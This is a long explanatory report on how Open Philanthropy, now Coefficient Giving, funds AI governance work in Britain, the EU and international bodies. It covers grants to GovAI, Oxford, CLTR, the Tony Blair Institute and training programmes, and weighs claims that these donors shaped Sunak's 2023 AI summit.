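# Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants in the UK, the EU and international institutions

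## Who is the funder, and how does it choose AI governance grants?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a US philanthropic funder and adviser that directs donors' money to causes including malaria, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It began working on AI in 2015 and is now the largest philanthropic funder of efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. Part of the money pays for work on AI governance, roughly the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Some of this work concerns the US government. The rest is meant to influence decisions elsewhere, through research centres at Oxford, think tanks in London, groups working on the European Union's AI Act, international bodies such as the OECD, and unofficial dialogue with China.

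People often claim that Open Philanthropy shifted its focus from the UK, the EU and international institutions to Washington after 2022. Testing this claim requires reading public lists of grants, which are easy to misread without some idea of whose money is being given and how the staff decide where it goes.

### Whose money it is

Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation is called Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that instead of hiring foundation staff, the couple worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate project that would research causes and recommend grants. The project became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the couple's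 fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion given away so far. Other donors have become more important. They provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Most of the staff who recommend grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, a company that generally pays no grants itself. According to Coefficient Giving, the company sends a formal recommendation to a body that holds funds, which may be its own public charity or an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body carries out the legal checks and makes the final decision. So most of what people call Open Philanthropy grants were payments from Good Ventures that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended.

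The old name had blurred the distinction between Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director explained that many outsiders treated the two as one organisation, a fair assumption when the staff had worked mainly for that one foundation. With the change, programmes became funds that other donors can join, and anyone tracing grants now has to check each fund's own list instead of a single central database.

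The organisation funds three kinds of AI work. One team funds technical safety research, which is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Other staff handle field-building, which includes fellowships, training and career support. Some of the money for field-building comes from a separate fund, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which has given more than $400 million across AI and other catastrophic risks. Luke Muehlhauser leads the governance work. He joined in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley.

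For years Muehlhauser's team handled both US and international policy. In July 2026 the organisation hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the US think tank Institute for Progress, to build a new team for American AI policy, and Muehlhauser renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says that Muehlhauser may still make some US grants, but the hope is that Watney will eventually take over all of them. It gives no budget for either team.

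### What counts as AI governance

Muehlhauser explained the team's thinking in December 2020, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He defined AI governance as the local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect how AI's development and deployment turn out for society. This includes companies' internal rules as well as statutes. The team would fund both research into what good governance looks like and efforts to get good ideas adopted.

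Within that wide field, the funder cares only about what it calls transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. Any kind of system with an impact that large would count. Muehlhauser's example was a narrow system that automates key parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and becomes the main cause of an accidental war. Such a system would not need human-level intelligence. Grantees need not share the funder's concern with transformative AI, as long as its staff think the work makes a good outcome more likely.

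The filter excludes much of what most people would call AI policy. In the 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, chief executive Berger and president Oehlsen wrote that they often find regulation of smaller-scale harms overly restrictive and are typically sceptical of rules that do little about worst-case risks. A European group working on biased hiring software, for example, would struggle to qualify, however good its work.

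### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser's main difficulty in 2020 was that he often could not tell whether reaching a policy goal would do good or harm. He called this sign uncertainty, after the plus or minus sign in front of the expected effect. A worked example in a footnote shows why it is more damaging than ordinary doubt about whether a campaign will succeed.

Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

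(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose a second $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 40% chance of achieving nothing, and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

(0.4 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The chance of a large success has not changed. Moving a fifth of the probability from "nothing happens" to "it backfires" has halved the value of the grant, and moving another fifth would wipe it out.

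A grant worth 20 units still does more good than harm on average, but it can fall short of the funder's standard, which is a minimum amount of benefit per dollar. In 2020, Open Philanthropy had not settled what that minimum should be for work on long-run risks. It described its approach as hits-based giving, meaning it accepted that many grants would achieve nothing if a few succeeded on a very large scale. Grants that cause harm are a much bigger problem for this approach than grants that achieve nothing.

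Muehlhauser's first example of a goal that might do either good or harm was tighter regulation of AI in the US and Europe. It might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Because he applied this uncertainty to both the US and Europe, it was a reason for caution about regulatory campaigns in either place, and it doesn't explain why the funder concentrates on the US.

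Because of this doubt, the team favoured work that would be useful whatever the answer turned out to be. It paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for training and institutions, and for better advice to governments and companies. It also backed a few goals that staff had come to believe in, such as methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance. He guessed that 22 of them went almost wholly to governance and that in 11 the share was below 35%, with the rest paying for technical research or work on other risks. These shares were rough and had no official role in budgeting, so any total for governance spending in the early years has a wide margin of error.

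By 2025 the funder was more specific about which policies it considered valuable. Berger and Oehlsen's list included requirements that large AI developers adopt certain safety and security practices. The two bills they named were both American, one in Congress and one in California. The list also included research into possible international institutions and ways for countries to coordinate. They said they had funded some, but not all, of the work listed.

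### How a grant comes about

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written while recruiting staff in May 2026, Muehlhauser (2026) described three ways that the AI teams' grants begin. Some start with an application, which the staff member investigating it often reshapes. Others renew or enlarge support for an existing grantee. For the rest, staff decide that an organisation should exist, look for someone to found it, and help to get it started. This last kind of grant takes far more staff time per dollar, but Muehlhauser wrote that the teams were moving towards it because they had not received good applications for many of the gaps they saw.

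Whatever the route, one staff member investigates whether the funder should support the project and how much to give. For AI and biosecurity, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The recommendation then goes to whichever body will pay.

For a time governance applicants also had an open door. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited ideas on six subjects:

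- technical AI governance, such as model testing and the monitoring of computing power
- the development of government policy
- the safety policies of leading AI companies
- international AI governance
- law
- strategic analysis and threat modelling

In its international category, the funder asked for work on broad multilateral governance and on cooperation among the main states. People and organisations from any country could apply, though organisations that US law does not recognise as charitable faced extra checks and possible delays. Applicants began with a form they could complete within an hour, and those who passed this stage wrote a fuller proposal. The criteria staff then used included whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk and whether the applicant had done such work well before.

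The same call is the best public guide to the size of a first grant. The funder typically prefers to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider a renewal, perhaps a larger one, once it has evidence of success. It suggested that projects needing less than $200,000 a year ideally look to other funders. It also set a higher bar for general support, which a recipient can spend as it chooses, than for project funding.

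Applications had overwhelmed the staff by October 2024, so they became more selective. The call for applications closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it wanted to spend more staff time finding and filling critical gaps itself. It also said it expected its governance giving to keep growing and would probably issue further calls at some point. The closure probably matters more to a small institute in Europe or Asia that nobody on the team knows than to a think tank in Washington, where the funder has been hiring grantmakers.

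Limited staff time also makes it hard to tell why an organisation did not get money. When a commenter asked why several well-regarded organisations still had funding gaps, Muehlhauser replied that some wanted a wider mix of funders, some could not use more money well enough to meet Open Philanthropy's standard for funding, and others were waiting because his colleagues had not had time to consider them. A short list of grants in Brussels or Geneva could therefore reflect either a judgement about those places or a shortage of staff to look at them.

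### How much money, and what the lists leave out

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants for 2025 at $409 million. This total includes $324.3 million from the main AI fund and $85 million from the catastrophic-risks fund, which pays for much of the field-building. It is slightly too broad because the second fund also covers areas other than AI, and it is incomplete because some grants are never made public.

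The bulletin's estimate of $1 billion for 2026 is based on a single sentence in Muehlhauser's recruiting post, in which he expected AI grants "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" from Good Ventures, with more from other donors. A Coefficient Giving job advertisement from the same month used a similar figure for AI and biosecurity together, which implies a lower forecast for AI. Both forecasts now seem out of date. In September Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone, up from $351 million in all of 2025.

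That is hard to reconcile with the organisation's overall budget. Berger expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and The Next Web reported that roughly half would go to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The other half would have to cover AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else. The mismatch may arise because the AI team counts the whole of a multi-year grant in the year it approves it. Either way, total AI funding seems to be on the order of $1 billion. None of these statements gives a separate figure for governance, either overall or outside the United States.

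The grant lists cannot completely fill that gap. Coefficient Giving commits in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to listing the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months. Some entries combine similar grants. Most grants up to mid-2025 have short written summaries, but later ones do not. Large grants can also be missing. Manifund found no entry for a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, months after the grant was announced. Totals for past years also change. The 2025 figure for the catastrophic-risks fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

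Deliberate omissions are a bigger problem for this report. In an earlier version of its policy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy gave examples of when it might not publish a grant. The recipient might live under a government with a history of targeting people who run charitable projects, or might work on a contentious political issue where publicity would help its opponents prepare. A university research centre will seldom fit either description, but a group trying to change a law or a partner inside China might. The public lists therefore probably understate those kinds of work more than they understate academic research.

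## What did the grants to Oxford's AI governance centres build?

The public lists probably cover university research better than other kinds of work, and they show grants at Oxford from 2017 to 2025. Apart from grants to the Oxford China Policy Lab, which works on US–China relations, the money went to three bodies. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large-scale risks to humanity until it closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and left the university in 2021. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is still part of the university.

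The grants mainly built GovAI, which started with a political scientist and a grant for two research assistants. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff and was spending $11.9 million a year. Its research and training are easy to document, but its effect on what governments do is much harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from GovAI itself.

### Inside the university

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) explains an early grant to FHI of just under $2 million (£1.6 million). Staff knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about advanced AI. They also had reservations, because much of the institute's best work came from Bostrom and the institute had little experience of policy analysis or advocacy. About £1 million of the grant went into reserves. Part of the grant helped to pay for a new Governance of AI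 Program, which became GovAI in 2018.

Allan Dafoe, who led the programme, had started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. Two gifts described in Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017) paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he worked in Oxford. The Future of Life Institute also funded him at Yale, with a $276,000 grant titled *Governance of AI Programme*. After Dafoe moved to Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £323,646 to the university for the same research.

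Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) records a much larger award, made in July 2018, of up to £13.4 million over three years. The funder eventually committed $12.25 million of this. The largest items included keeping and recruiting staff for the governance programme, biosecurity research and a training programme, but the funder published no breakdown. The institute also received three awards totalling $5.6 million for research scholars and doctoral places, not specifically for governance. Any total for GovAI that counts only grants made in its own name therefore leaves out an unknown and possibly large sum from its early years.

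### Why GovAI left, and who held its money

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and that the centre's status within the university depended on his appointment. Staff had already been considering a move, partly because a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overheads. Most of the centre's members were also based at other universities, companies and think tanks by then.

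Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had been with the group since Yale, took over as acting director. In his review of 2021 for GovAI, he wrote that leaving had given the centre more freedom in hiring, fundraising and designing programmes, and that it would use this freedom to expand training and policy work. These two areas later grew most. Independence also meant that GovAI survived when FHI closed three years later.

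The move created a conflict of interest, because Dafoe was to help lead an organisation that studied the regulation of AI companies while he worked for one. When a reader raised this under the announcement, a GovAI staff member replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear interest. The centre later published a policy and said that it did not accept money from private companies. Refusing that money protects GovAI's independence from the industry but leaves it more reliant on a small group of foundations.

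For most of this period GovAI, the best-known British centre for AI governance research, could not receive grants directly because it was not a legal entity. In 2020 Open Philanthropy sent $450,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity that supports university research groups. The next grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which acted as fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that takes in donations and handles matters such as payroll and accounts for a project that is not a legal entity. The sponsor's legal entity later changed its name to Effective Ventures. GovAI separated from it in 2024 and set up a US charity, which controls a British subsidiary.

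### The grants

The table covers the awards for Dafoe's work and those made to GovAI by name. All the GovAI amounts except the last come from Open Philanthropy's grant list.

| Date | Amount | Recipient or route | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|---|
| July 2017 | $299,320 | Yale University | Dafoe's research |
| 2018 | $429,770 | University of Oxford | Dafoe's research |
| May 2020 | $450,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher |
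| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Field-building, over two years |
| After December 2021 | $19,200 | GovAI | A research assistant |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | GovAI | Workshop on computing power |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | GovAI | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | GovAI | General support |
| November 2024 | $1,000,000 | GovAI | General support, in two grants |
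| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | GovAI | General support, in two grants |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | GovAI | Field-building |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | GovAI | General support |

The grants to GovAI by name total $15.8 million. The true figure is higher, because Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions another grant, from May 2025, without giving its size. About four-fifths of the $15.8 million came after 2022, including more than $9.7 million in the nine months from October 2024.

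In March 2024, Open Philanthropy revised the published amount of its 2023 grant to GovAI to $1.5 million. The amount rose to $3 million in July 2024, according to Good Ventures. A total of the funder's 2023 grants compiled in spring 2024 would therefore have included only half of what GovAI eventually received.

The last individual grant page dates from June 2025, about when the funder stopped writing summaries for new grants, so the lack of later pages is little evidence of whether support continued into 2026. The two organisations have stayed close, and Coefficient Giving is one of the partners that have proposed projects for a newer, non-research track of GovAI's London fellowship.

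### How far GovAI depends on this funder

GovAI does not publish each donor's share of its income. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) called Open Philanthropy the centre's largest funder to date and said that the centre had relied on a small number of main funders. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists donations up to July 2022: almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of that total, though the list leaves out some other donors whom GovAI had thanked.

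For recent years, the grants can only be compared with GovAI's total spending. GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025, about $18 million in total. The known grants from October 2024 to June 2025 equal a little over half of that, but the funder's actual share of the spending may differ because a grant can pay for later years. *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* (2024) describes one such award, which was for two years. Still, it would be surprising if any other donor had given as much.

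GovAI has slowly been trying to broaden its funding. It planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) listed the same hire as an aim for 2025. Other donors it has named include Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also sat on GovAI's advisory board from its relaunch until 2024, when a formal board of directors replaced it. None of this shows that Open Philanthropy directed GovAI's research, and most of the money was general support rather than project funding. But GovAI depends so heavily on Open Philanthropy that it would struggle to maintain its present size if the funder lost interest.

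### What the researchers produced

GovAI's early research was closer to political science and history than to policy advice. Its 2021 output included a survey of 524 machine learning researchers and a study of the Baruch Plan, the failed US proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. The Baruch Plan study concluded that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. Dafoe and others also argued for research on how AI systems could cooperate with people and with each other, which led to a $15 million foundation for such research. GovAI researchers later studied whether EU rules would spread abroad, known as the Brussels effect.

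From 2023 the work moved closer to decisions that governments and companies were facing. One line of research, compute governance, studies computing hardware as a way to control AI development. Officials can detect large collections of chips, count them and deny access to them, which is harder to do with data and algorithms because they are easy to copy and hard to trace. Very few firms make the most advanced chips. Researchers at GovAI and elsewhere set out this argument in a 2024 report, and warned that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power.

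GovAI also worked on safety cases with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They developed a template for a simple safety case, in which a developer tries to show that a model is too weak at hacking to add much to existing risk.

A newer team tries to quantify threats. In a December 2025 report, Luca Righetti asked what companies' tests of biological capabilities imply about the danger of an attack. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and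 five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and reached similar central estimates, but with wide uncertainty. The exact figures deserve little weight, but the method is more useful because readers can see which assumptions they would have to dispute to reach a different answer.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 36 research papers and shorter pieces for 2025, some written mainly by people outside GovAI. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year. This is a substantial output for the money, although a count of papers doesn't show how good they were or who used them.

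### Fellows and alumni

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship in which people new to the field complete a supervised research project. The fellowship has grown faster than the rest of the organisation.

| Year | Fellows | Applications |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 |

The number of fellows in 2025 is uncertain. The director's introduction to the annual report gives 74, but 81 fits the 125% increase that GovAI reported. GovAI planned for about 100 fellows in 2026. A smaller scheme offers one-year posts to researchers, and 15 people held them in 2025.

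GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after finishing. Most of the others are studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including AI safety more broadly. Recent fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and think tanks such as RAND. Others joined Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so some of the philanthropic money has trained staff for the companies whose conduct GovAI studies. An early participant in the one-year scheme founded an organisation for dialogue between US and Chinese researchers.

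It is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. In GovAI's 2024 survey, respondents estimated, on average, that the fellowship had sped up their careers by a year and raised their future impact by half. These are former fellows' own guesses about a programme that had chosen them, and the survey had no comparison group. GovAI had more than 200 applications for each place in 2025, and people selected from so many applicants have good prospects even without a fellowship. A fairer test would also follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. GovAI would be in a good position to run one because it has begun a database of what its alumni do next.

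### How much of the work is aimed at Washington?

GovAI's plans have focused increasingly on the US, though it doesn't publish what percentage of its work is directed there. In its report on 2023, it said it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington. A year later, it said it had spent "comparatively less time" with US policymakers than with those in Britain and the EU, and set out to spend more.

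In 2025 GovAI hired two researchers to work on US policy and ran its first fellowship in Washington. Its researchers advised on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, and compared the cost of building data centres in the US and the United Arab Emirates. For 2026 it planned a Washington office, a larger fellowship there and a course for congressional and executive staff. The advertisement for its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes GovAI as a think tank founded at Yale in 2016, but GovAI's own history places its founding at Oxford in 2018.

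The research has shifted towards the US less than the programmes have. Judging by titles and summaries, about five of the 36 items listed for 2025 are specifically about US policy, officials or infrastructure, and two are about a single British or European policy or law. Most of the rest deal with company safety practices, AI agents or threats, and could be useful to any government. The British side has also grown. GovAI moved from Oxford to a larger office in central London in April 2025, partly to be nearer to policymakers. Its grants went to an organisation based in the UK, but they can't all count as spending on UK policy, and the part that supports US work is probably rising.

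### Has it influenced policy?

The most convincing evidence is the posts that people connected to GovAI have held. GovAI has lent staff to Britain's technology department, its AI Security Institute and the OECD. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Jade Leung, whom GovAI named as an affiliate when it relaunched, had by late 2025 become the UK prime minister's AI adviser and the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. Such posts give people a real chance to affect decisions, but they don't show which decisions changed as a result.

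Citations are weaker evidence, because they show that people close to policy read a paper but not that it changed any legislator's vote. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper co-written by several GovAI researchers, was among the first detailed arguments for regulating the most capable models. Witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of the US Congress, and it appears in the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. Part of the credit for the paper belongs to co-authors from other organisations.

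A government's adoption of an idea that GovAI had studied is even weaker evidence of influence. GovAI wrote in its 2023 report that the US government was exploring measures like those in GovAI's papers on computing power, including a requirement that cloud companies check their customers' identities. But the US order linked in the report dates from January 2021, well before GovAI's work on the subject. The research may have helped officials refine the idea, but it cannot have been the source.

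Open Philanthropy has not published an assessment that would settle what the grants achieved. In 2017 it listed questions to ask later about its FHI grant, such as what new staff had produced and which research had mattered most. Its pages on GovAI since 2021 are a few sentences long and describe what each grant was for. On the public evidence, GovAI clearly gained the policy experience that Open Philanthropy had worried its parent institute, FHI, lacked, but whether governments made better decisions as a result is a matter of judgement.

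### Back to the university

In March 2025 the funder granted the University of Oxford itself £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The grant pays for a technical AI governance programme within the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, including support for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty.

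Technical AI governance means technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI, as distinct from technical safety research. If a government wants to hold companies accountable for AI agents that make purchases or sign contracts online, someone first has to work out how to attach a reliable identifier to each agent, what activity to log and who should be able to see the logs. Lawyers can't write a workable rule until engineers have answered these questions, and few people are trained in both law and engineering.

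The funder has not explained why it chose a university for the new programme after GovAI had gained so much from leaving one. It probably did so because a university, unlike a think tank, can award degrees and appoint academics. The programme's expertise partly overlaps with GovAI's. Robert Trager, the initiative's co-director, also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Toby Ord is a senior researcher at the initiative and sits on GovAI's board. The grant page sets no targets for student numbers or output, and a doctoral student who began in autumn 2025 would have had little more than a year to work.

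## Which UK think tanks and training programmes did it fund?

Open Philanthropy made its two main grants to British policy groups outside Oxford in the second half of 2024. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, got £4 million and an offer of up to £3 million more. The Tony Blair Institute got $636,000. Open Philanthropy also paid for fellowships and shared offices for people entering the field.

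In 2023, as Rishi Sunak's government prepared an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, critics accused donors worried about human extinction of steering British AI policy. Some of Open Philanthropy's money had reached people who advised that government. But the think-tank grants came too late to have prompted the summit, and nobody has publicly traced a government decision to a grant.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

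The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works on extreme risks, including those from AI and engineered pandemics. According to the EA Forum, it advises officials, looks for weaknesses in their policies and helps to place outside experts in government. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to CLTR of £4 million (about $5.1 million) over three years for general support. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under both AI and biosecurity, so the amount spent on AI governance is unknown.

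The grant was about $1.7 million a year, near the top of the range the funder prefers for a first award. This was probably a first award, because the funder usually mentions earlier support on its grant pages and did not on this one.

Open Philanthropy offered the additional £3 million as matching funds, to be paid at one pound for every pound CLTR raised. Raising the full £3 million would have brought the total to £10 million, including £7 million from Open Philanthropy. Matching offers can persuade other donors to give and make the recipient less dependent on one funder, though some of those donors might have given anyway.

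It is not clear whether CLTR raised enough to claim the full match. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* repeats the terms of the offer but gives no result, deadline or rule about which donations counted. The published dollar amounts imply an exchange rate of $1.28 to the pound for the main grant and $1.33 for the match, so staff apparently converted the two sums on different days. This is only weak evidence that the match was paid later, because a later edit to the page would also explain the difference.

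CLTR was well established before these grants. By June 2022 it had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports GovAI, and in its annual report for that year it reported over £1 million from a private foundation. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023. Open Philanthropy was helping a proven group to grow, whereas it had supported GovAI since its early days with two research assistants.

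### The Tony Blair Institute

The November 2024 grant to the Tony Blair Institute was much narrower. Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years for AI governance projects led by Jakob Mökander. His team planned to publish papers, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings.

Open Philanthropy did not explain its choice. It presumably chose the institute because one run by a former prime minister can get meetings with ministers and officials more easily than a new research group can. The grant is unlikely to have changed the institute as a whole. Its major funders include Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, according to StationLM's *The UK Government’s AI Obsession is a Big Risk w/ Will Dunn*, a podcast summary. Open Philanthropy has published no account of what the papers and briefings achieved.

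### Training programmes

Open Philanthropy began supporting British training earlier, and by March 2022 it was funding a student fellowship in Cambridge. The organisation now called ERA took over that fellowship, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support with £661,720 for students researching existential risks of all kinds. It later recommended a larger grant, solely for AI, to fund two fellowship programmes and a conference.

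Open Philanthropy also funded Pivotal Research, which guides undergraduate and graduate students through research on global catastrophic risks. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity and research centre that provides space and other support to the city's AI safety community, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reports that ARENA, a London course for engineers who want to do technical safety research, received £845,790.

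| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Governance or technical? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| ERA | £661,720 | Cambridge student fellowship | Existential risks in general |
| ERA | £1,876,458 | Two AI fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance | Both |
| Pivotal Research | £686,000 | Student research fellowships | Catastrophic risks in general |
| LISA | £640,000 | Shared workspace in London, over two years | Both, share unknown |
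| LISA | £563,600 | General support | Both, share unknown |
| LISA | £1,268,000 | General support, March 2025 | Both, share unknown |
| ARENA | £845,790 | Training for research engineers | Technical |

These grants total about £6.5 million, more than the two think tanks received before any matching money. The full total is higher because the table leaves out the 2022 Cambridge grant and earlier support for ARENA. Only the ERA conference was wholly about governance, specifically its technical side. Staff listed all of this money under capacity building for catastrophic risks rather than the funder's main AI heading, so a count of AI governance grants would miss it.

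It is also unclear how much of this spending is aimed at British policy. ERA accepts applicants from any country, and a fellow trained in Cambridge may go on to work in Washington, in Brussels or at an AI company. The grants show that the funder regards Britain as a good place to train people, but not necessarily that it wants to change what the British government does.

### Did donors steer Sunak's government?

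Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, just after hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence letter comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war (ITPro Today, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit*, 2023). By October he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, 2023). In a speech at the Royal Society a week before the summit on 1 and 2 November, he raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence and become extinct (Heale, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, 2023).

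Some journalists and campaigners attributed this language to donors' influence. They criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for work on extinction risk. In April 2023, two months before Sunak announced the summit, the left-wing outlet Novara Media published Tiratelli's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*. That autumn Politico reported that groups linked to the movement had growing influence on AI policy in Britain and the United States, as Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* noted.

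The most detailed allegations came in October from a campaign group, in The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023). They concerned the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government body that prepared the summit and later became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The group pointed to two researchers with ties to Open Philanthropy:

- Paul Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked. He was also living with the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The research centre that Christiano later co-founded became one of the Taskforce's partners.
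- David Krueger had received two Open Philanthropy grants, of $1 million and $250,000, along with money from other donors in the movement. He had also helped to arrange a $2.4 million grant to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

The ties are real, and The Citizens took the details about Christiano from Open Philanthropy's disclosures. But it concluded from these ties that effective altruism and the technology industry had together put extinction on the agenda, without citing any advice that either man gave or any decision that changed as a result. The report's other two profiles, of the investor Matt Clifford and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly cover their links to technology companies, which may matter but have little to do with philanthropic grants.

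A broader version of the criticism is that, even without private connections, a donor can shape policy by paying many people to study one danger, because those are the experts ministers find when they suddenly want advice. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes how the prospect of extinction can make every other problem with AI look small, and links this to funding, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research.

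Open Philanthropy has faced similar accusations in the United States. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited research that named it as by far the largest of a small circle of donors behind groups seeking strict AI regulation. The organisation rejected the accusation, Fortune (2025) reported. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving describes itself as nonpartisan and says a growing number of experts in universities, industry and government share its concern about catastrophe. It also expects many strong applicants to disagree with most of its AI staff. This is a fair answer to a charge of partisanship but a weaker one to a charge of influence, because a funder that welcomes disagreement still chooses which organisations get the money to grow.

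Neither the CLTR grant nor the Tony Blair Institute grant can have influenced Sunak's government. The CLTR grant came nine months after the Bletchley summit and a month after Sunak lost office, and the Tony Blair Institute's came a year after the summit. Sunak also had many other reasons to worry about AI in 2023, including the scientists' letter and the rapid spread of ChatGPT.

The wider group of donors may still have influenced the government. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had been supporting CLTR for years, and Open Philanthropy had been funding Oxford researchers since 2017. This money probably gave the government more specialists to call on and led ministers to take extinction more seriously. It is unknown whether Sunak would have held much the same summit without this funding. There is no evidence that donors directed the government, rather than paying for expertise that it then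 chose to use.

Any such influence also had limits. Labour won the July 2024 election, and its January 2025 AI plan focused on economic growth and public services. Shearer and Davies (2026) criticise Labour for deferring too much to big technology companies, not for being preoccupied with human extinction.

### British policy since the grants

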